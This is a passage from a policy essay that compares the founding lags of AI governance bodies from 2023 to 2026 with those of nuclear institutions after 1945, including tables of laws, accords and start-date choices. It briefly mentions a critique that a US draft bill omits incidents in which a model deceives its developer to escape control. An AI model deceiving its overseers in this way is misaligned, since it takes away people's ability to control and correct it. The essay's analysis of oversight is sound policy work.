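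The September text contained no dates. By mid-October the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force and the six companies then agreed on deadlines on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

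- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" the minimum standards but "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

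Neither deadline had passed by early December 2026, so the accord's second date in the table is a forecast. All the dates in the nuclear table are for events that had already happened.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies, had already promised in July 2023 to let outside experts test their models. The accord adds to that promise, because an audit of a company's controls covers more than a test of one model. But counting each promise as wholly new would exaggerate how much companies have agreed to since 2023.

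### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together several governments and a different group of companies. On 9 November 2026 they signed three sets of commitments, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full.

The signers promised to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. In the third set, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signers recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents.

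None of these promises has a deadline, and some of the wording is very tentative. On incidents, the signers agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). That seems fair on enforcement, but the shutdown promise is more concrete than anything in the four summit declarations because it names something a developer must be able to do to its own model.

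The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

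The published texts differ too. In the Canadian version, the signers want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. Nuclear negotiators took decades to agree on verification, but the Paris Call does not specify who would verify what.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four main promises: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the accord and the Paris Call. Of the last two, both from 2026, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. No Chinese company signed either, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. The 2026 texts are more detailed in places, but each covers only some of the frontier AI companies.

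Two other texts from late 2026 show how fast promises were accumulating. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed, but the Paris Call seven weeks later cites the appeal as part of its groundwork. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that a private foundation drafted them after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. The table omits the September appeal because it resembles several already listed, and the principles because their drafter was not a government. Including them would not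 change any of the founding lags that matter.

### The United Nations panel and Guterres's deadline

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities without telling governments what to do, and their remit excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers can exchange views there, but the Dialogue cannot make rules.

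The panel had no members until 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The lag is 2.7 years if measured to the resolution and 3.2 years if measured to the appointments.

This is the closest match between the two lists, because in both cases the General Assembly created a body by resolution, without needing ratification. It created the UN Atomic Energy Commission 171 days after Hiroshima and the AI panel exactly 1,000 days after ChatGPT's release. On this measure nuclear governance was almost six times as fast, and the atomic commission had the larger task. The commission failed despite its early start, and the AI panel, with its more modest task, may last longer.

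On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework is still a proposal. Guterres had also welcomed the idea of an AI counterpart to the IAEA in June 2023, 194 days after ChatGPT's release. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came 223 days after Hiroshima, so the first proposals took about the same time to appear, but the report set out a detailed plan, while Guterres was only supporting an idea.

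If governments met his new deadline, the framework would be in place about five years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the IAEA took 12 years from 1945. But the deadline gives governments only a year, far less than they needed to set up the IAEA after Eisenhower's speech.

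## Listing the AI laws and when they bind

Laws are harder to date than promises, because a government may propose a law in one year, adopt it in another and begin enforcing it in a third. The European Union proposed its AI law before ChatGPT existed but could not fine the developer of a frontier model until August 2026. Chinese regulators could enforce rules on chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

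The table therefore gives four dates for each measure aimed at frontier developers. The adoption date is the date of the final vote or, for American measures, of the governor's or president's signature. The lag runs from 30 November 2022, the provisional start date used earlier, to the date when enforcement powers first take effect.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | First duty on developers | First power to enforce | Lag |
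|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 258 days |
| Biden's executive order | – | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 | January 2024 (revoked 20 January 2025) | 1.2 years |
| California's SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | Never | – |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 3.1 years |
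| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 (no fines for at least a year) | 3.1 years |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 3.7 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 (due) | 1 January 2027 (due) | 4.1 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Early 2023 | 17 May 2024 | After five ratifications | Left to each country | – |

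Although entry into force was the best single date for the nuclear institutions, it works badly for a law that phases in its duties. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but developers had no new duties that day. The date when regulators can first enforce a law is a closer match for the day the IAEA or the AEC began to operate.

### The EU AI Act and the AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications (examples from Euronews, 2025). It had no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments added some in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed stricter ones in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous.

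Under the final Act, anyone who releases a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

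The AI Office, a department of the Commission, checks compliance. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Office could not investigate developers or fine them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). During that year, it received information from developers and discussed compliance with them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had formal powers, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (The 7% maximum that negotiators announced in 2023 is for banned practices.)

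According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Act's drafters meant the Office to use these powers in order, starting with requests for documents, because it cannot judge a developer's compliance without reliable information. A developer can be fined just for refusing such a request. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the powers cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, so they apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

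It is less clear how often the Office will use these powers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal measures if those fail. Coverage also has a gap, because the European Commission gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply. This gap matters less each month as developers replace their leading models.

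### Counting the months in Europe

The AI Act has the longest history of any law in the table, so the choice of dates affects its count most. The counts below are in whole months.

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Adoption, May 2024 | 37 |
| Proposal | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 |
| Proposal | First duty on new frontier models, August 2025 | 51 |
| Proposal | First power to enforce that duty, August 2026 | 63 |
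| Adoption | First duty on new frontier models | 14 |
| Adoption | First power to enforce that duty | 26 |

It took 63 months, or a little over five years, to get from the proposal to the first duty that the AI Office could enforce against a frontier developer. The count falls to 37 months if it stops at adoption. It falls to 14 if it runs from adoption to when the first duty took effect, because that leaves out three years of negotiation and the year before that duty could be enforced.

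Counting from ChatGPT's release has a similar effect. It puts the adoption of the EU AI Act at only 1.5 years, but the Commission had published its draft 19 months before the release.

The 63-month count is arguably too harsh on the EU, since the 2021 draft had no specific rules for the models in question. Counting from December 2022, when national governments first agreed on rules for them, gives 43 months, the same as the time between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the IAEA statute's entry into force. The American law of 1946 was much faster by either measure. The AEC took over the country's nuclear plants about 15 months after Truman asked Congress for legislation.

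### The delay that Europe adopted in 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cooley, another law firm, it did so because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and both industry and national governments had complained. The amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), days before the postponed duties would have begun.

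The rules for most high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and toys apply from August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review, and the package enlarged the AI Office's role. Frontier developers therefore gained time only for any high-risk systems they also sell.

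The EU took about eight months to pass this delay, compared with 37 months to adopt the Act itself. Until a law's start date arrives, legislators can still change it, and they can do so much faster than they passed the law.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California matters because several leading developers are based there. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon.

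The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a different approach.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and focused on disclosure. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

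SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

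No state official approves a framework or tests a model before release. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company of that size. A lawsuit would also expose a company that had ignored its own published safety rules.

SB 53 took just under 12 months from its introduction to its first enforceable duty. If we count from the introduction of SB 1047, the earlier bill that failed, California took almost 23 months and ended up with a weaker law than that bill proposed. Leaving out the failure makes the record look much better, as it does with the UN Atomic Energy Commission. But in California, the failure led directly to a law that survived, within a year and under the same senator and governor.

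### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so the law's adoption could be dated to either signing.

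The amendments brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's summary of the final text. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York is also creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. California has no equivalent regulator. The attorney general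 can take violators to court.

None of these duties had started by early December 2026. The RAISE Act would appear on a list of adopted laws starting in December 2025, a full year before any developer had to obey it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024. Earlier versions had lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended that May. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

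The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. South Korea's frontier AI law is in force, but the fines are on hold because the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

China moved faster than any other government in the table. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and began enforcing the final version 126 days later. Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data, label synthetic images and video, and keep illegal content out of their models' output. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator.

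Officials can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service and impose the penalties in China's existing cybersecurity and data laws. By this measure, China took about three months less to put enforceable AI rules in place than the United States took to pass an atomic energy law.

The Chinese rules, however, mainly address the content that models produce for the public, including politically forbidden content, which is not the danger that worries most writers on frontier AI. They don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous system kept inside a laboratory. China's response to ChatGPT also built on earlier rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023 and already covered AI-written text.

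China has added to these rules piece by piece. It has required labels on a wider range of AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that mentions AI took effect in January 2026. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That announcement belongs in the table's first column at most, because it is only a plan to propose rules.

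### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the EU were among those that signed on the first day.

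The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Signing alone does not bind a country to carry it out. News reports in September 2024 called it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It was that kind of treaty, but it was not yet in force, and it had still not taken effect a year after the signing ceremony.

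Ratification would put few direct duties on developers. Each country can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention has no inspectors. The closest nuclear comparison is the NPT without the IAEA's safeguards, though the convention's commitments are far less specific than the NPT's.

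### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

The United States imposed a binding federal duty on frontier developers before Europe did, and then removed it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under the order, developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The department began requiring these reports in January 2024.

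President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted 448 days, and its reporting duty had applied for less than a year. Biden could issue the order quickly because it did not need Congress, which also made it easy for his successor to revoke.

Congress did not replace it. In mid-2025, Republicans instead tried to use the federal budget bill to ban state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A later attempt to put similar language into the annual defence bill also failed, according to *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) by 5 Calls, a campaign group that opposed the ban.

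Trump then directed federal agencies, in an executive order of 11 December 2025, to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The next attempt offered federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. In June 2026, days after Trump ordered a voluntary system for early government access to new models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, welcomed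 the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

The draft borrowed heavily from the state laws but did not match them exactly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader in that it did not require anyone to have been harmed, but that it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

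### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary written that week, described this as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the override of state laws, as their statement on Capitol Releases explains.

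The pace then slowed. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If we dated American legislation from the FRONTIER Act's introduction, we would mistake seven weeks of drafting for quick regulation.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans had sought 18 months earlier.

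The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they were released or used internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The US AI centre could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

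In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, also promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger. The proposal is still a discussion draft and has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

None of the three was law by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every bill it has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by the count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and the firm expects AI to be at the top of the agenda in January. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto any that pass.

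The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it was signed. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the proposal's biggest problem. If the new Congress passed the act and Trump signed it on 3 January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028, 5.6 years after ChatGPT's release.

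## Choosing the start date

A duty that began in July 2028 would come 5.6 years after ChatGPT's release, but almost 16 years after the 2012 experiment that set off the current wave of AI research. The nuclear interval also depends on the starting event. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days after Hiroshima and 7.6 years after the discovery of fission. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both intervals from the same kind of event.

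### The candidates

The earliest serious candidate for the nuclear start date is December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), three leading physicists soon worked out independently, all within about a week, that fission might sustain a chain reaction.

The closest AI event to the discovery of fission is the deep-learning breakthrough of September 2012, when a network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning trains networks of simple computing units arranged in many layers, and much of the field switched to it after the contest. Like fission, it was a research result that experts understood long before most politicians did. The match is imperfect because physicists needed only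 weeks to get from fission to the idea of a bomb, while nobody could have worked out today's AI risks from a program that labelled photographs.

Another option is to count from the start of a large programme, such as the Manhattan Project. The National Park Service dates the army's Manhattan District to 18 June 1942, while the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project -- Its Story* gives 13 August. Ord counts from September 1942, when General Groves took charge, and Zaidi and Dafoe start in October 1941. The best reason to count from 1942 is that, by Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

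The AI candidate here is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. GPT-3 showed that a much larger model could do many tasks without being trained separately for each, which gave companies a reason to spend heavily. But it was the product of a large programme, since Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

Hiroshima and ChatGPT were both public shocks. Before Hiroshima, few politicians knew that the bomb existed. Even Truman learned of the project only the day after Roosevelt died, according to the National Park Service. ChatGPT revealed no such secret, but it had a million users within days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

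The Soviet test of 29 August 1949, which gave the United States its first nuclear rival, is a sensible starting point for international agreements. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The 1949 date doesn't work for national laws, because the Atomic Energy Act came three years earlier.

OpenAI had rivals within four months of releasing ChatGPT. In March 2023, Anthropic released its first Claude model and the Chinese company Baidu presented a chatbot called Ernie Bot. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. GPT-4 was far more capable than the model behind ChatGPT, and Britain announced its AI taskforce six weeks later. But GPT-4 came from OpenAI rather than a rival, so it doesn't correspond to the Soviet test, and no other nuclear event matches it well.

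### Founding lags under matched pairs

The table applies the three usable pairs to four institutions. The counts end on the days when Truman signed the American law, the British institute opened, and the General Assembly adopted its resolutions on the two UN bodies.

| Start events | US Atomic Energy Act | British AI institute | UN Atomic Energy Commission | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: fission (December 1938) and deep learning (September 2012) | 7.6 years | 11.1 years | 7.1 years | 12.9 years |
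| Large programme: Manhattan Project (June 1942) and GPT-3 (May 2020) | 4.1 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |
| Public shock: Hiroshima (August 1945) and ChatGPT (November 2022) | 360 days | 337 days | 171 days | 1,000 days |

For the national institutions, the comparison depends on the start date. The British institute and the American law took nearly the same time to follow the public shocks, though they had very different powers. The institute took three and a half years longer than the law if the count starts at the scientific discoveries.

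The middle row is too uncertain to show whether nuclear or AI governance was built faster. The American law came 3.9 to 4.8 years after the Manhattan Project began, depending on which start date is used, and the British institute came 4.3 years after Microsoft's investment.

The UN bodies give a steadier result. The atomic commission was faster in every row, by between 1.6 and 5.8 years.

Moving a start date back adds the same amount of time to every institution for that technology. Hiroshima was bombed 6.6 years after the earlier start date for fission, and ChatGPT was released 10.2 years after the earlier start date for deep learning. The difference between these two intervals accounts for the whole change between the top and bottom rows. It reflects how long each technology took to get from the laboratory to the public, and it counts against governments only if they should have acted during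 that time.

The choice of start date also changes the deadline for setting up an international AI agency as quickly as the IAEA. The agency would have to start work by May 2031 if we count from the discoveries, November 2034 if we count from the public shocks, and July 2035 if we count from the large programmes.

### The same age: August 1949 and December 2026

5 December 2026 was 1,466 days after ChatGPT's release. Counting the same number of days from the bombing of Hiroshima gives 11 August 1949, 18 days before the first Soviet nuclear test.

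| | 11 August 1949 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law in the leading country | US Atomic Energy Act, with the AEC at work since January 1947 | No federal US law on frontier AI, but a state law in force in California |
| Laws elsewhere | Atomic energy acts in Britain and Canada | Rules in force in the EU, China and South Korea |
| Government testing institutes | None separate from the atomic agencies | Britain and ten other countries |
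| Major promises by states or companies | None | Nine since July 2023 |
| UN body | A commission that had given up 13 days earlier | A scientific panel and a discussion forum |
| International inspectors | None | None |

Neither AI governance nor nuclear governance had international inspectors. AI governance had more entries, spread across more countries, while nuclear governance had a national law in the only country with the bomb.

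Four years after their respective start dates, AI and nuclear diplomacy were at different stages. On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Four years after Hiroshima, the UN talks on international control of nuclear energy had already failed.

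Someone reading the list for August 1949 could have predicted little of what came next. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The international institutions then hardly changed for almost eight years, until the IAEA began work. AI governance could therefore add no international bodies and still keep its lead in them until late 2034.

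Under the other two pairs of start dates, early December 2026 corresponds to late December 1948 (counting from the large programmes) or February 1953 (counting from the discoveries). On all three equivalent dates, the AEC was running the American programme and no international nuclear agency was operating, so that part of the comparison is the same whichever start date is used.

### The objection that AI has had no Hiroshima

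Hiroshima was also the first time nuclear weapons caused mass harm. By Ord's figures, the bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and note that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". Stan (2026) reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* that Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, has warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima". On this view, the AI institutions were created before the kind of event that prompted the nuclear ones.

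Governments deserve some credit for setting up the AI institutes without a disaster to push them. But a lag measured from the first mass harm cannot be calculated for AI, because that harm has not yet happened. By this measure, AI governance would appear further ahead each day until a catastrophe occurred, even if governments did nothing more.

Hiroshima may also have had less effect than the objection implies. In RWTH Aachen's article on nuclear history and AI, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT entered into force more than 24 years after the bombings, which supports her view.

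### How scientists tried to restrain the work, 1938–1945

If AI has had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, its present situation may be closer to the years between the discovery of fission and the bombing. Most attempts at restraint in those years came from scientists. Hatz found several studies of this period and reads it as an implicit analogy for AI today, when researchers expect much more powerful systems soon.

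Before anyone had discovered fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, patented it in 1934, and by 1936 had persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports that most other scientists took little interest in the danger for at least five years, partly because the physics seemed speculative.

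After Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, Szilard tried to organise a pact among physicists to delay publishing their research. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters and cables. In March 1939, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, learned that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Physicists in Washington and Britain promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

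The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, but they refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and wrongly believed that Americans had already published the main result. The pact lasted less than three weeks. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April.

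A second attempt in 1940 was more successful. Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold several papers, including Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor and Louis Turner's outline of how to make plutonium. The US government's uranium committee left censorship to the physicists. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, a committee he led controlled all American publication on the subject without government involvement.

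Breit's committee began work 18 months after the discovery of fission. The closest AI counterpart is probably OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse. The restriction came 6.4 years after the deep-learning breakthrough, applied to one company's model, and lasted nine months.

It is hard to tell how much the secrecy mattered. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's result might have changed their course. Ord also thinks withholding it probably helped, but points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

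Katja Grace wrote a study of Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. She also found that his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, led to the uranium committee but apparently not to the later acceleration of the American programme.

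Scientists had less influence once the government took over. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Ord regrets that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and Groves fired many of the signers. Ord concludes that the scientists foresaw the main issues and had some successes, but did not obviously do good overall.

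AI governance looks well ahead of nuclear governance before Hiroshima, when there was no atomic energy law, no civilian agency and no UN negotiation. But secrecy explains much of the gap. Congress could not have debated a law on a project that most of its members knew nothing about. By contrast, researchers published their deep learning work openly, so lawmakers could have acted at any point in the ten years before ChatGPT.

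Hiroshima and the release of ChatGPT are therefore the fairest start dates for judging governments, because that is when most politicians had to take notice. The experts knew earlier, so the discoveries are a better starting point for judging them, and by that measure physicists acted sooner than AI researchers.

### How to spot a biased choice

Starting the two counts from different kinds of event can make either field look much faster, even when every date is correct. If the nuclear count starts with the discovery of fission and the AI count with the release of ChatGPT, the British institute came about eight times as fast as the American law. If they start with Hiroshima and deep learning instead, the American law came about eleven times as fast as the institute.

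Bias is harder to spot when an author uses a fair pair of start dates but reports only that pair. The near tie of 360 and 337 days is accurate, but a reader who sees only those figures won't learn that counting from the discoveries puts the institute three and a half years behind.

An author can also move just one of the two start dates. Starting the AI count at GPT-4 cuts the British institute's lag from 337 days to 233. If the nuclear count still starts at Hiroshima, the institute appears to have taken about two-thirds as long as the American law. Anyone who moves the AI start date to a later, more powerful model should also name the matching nuclear event.

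## Scoring what each institution can compel

The United States founded the AEC about as quickly as Britain founded its AI institute. But when the AEC started work in January 1947, it owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States, and anyone who kept some without its permission risked five years in prison. When the British institute opened, it could ask companies for their models, but they could refuse.

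A tally of founding dates counts each of these as one body. It also favours governments that choose weak bodies, because those are the quickest to create. A government that replaced a planned regulator with three advisory offices would look faster even though it could do less.

### Six powers and three grades

A fairer comparison starts with a company or government that doesn't want to cooperate and asks what the body can do about it. Six powers cover most of the answer:

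- Information: can it demand documents and reports?
- Inspection: can it examine the plant, the material or the model itself?
- Standards: can it set rules that others must follow?
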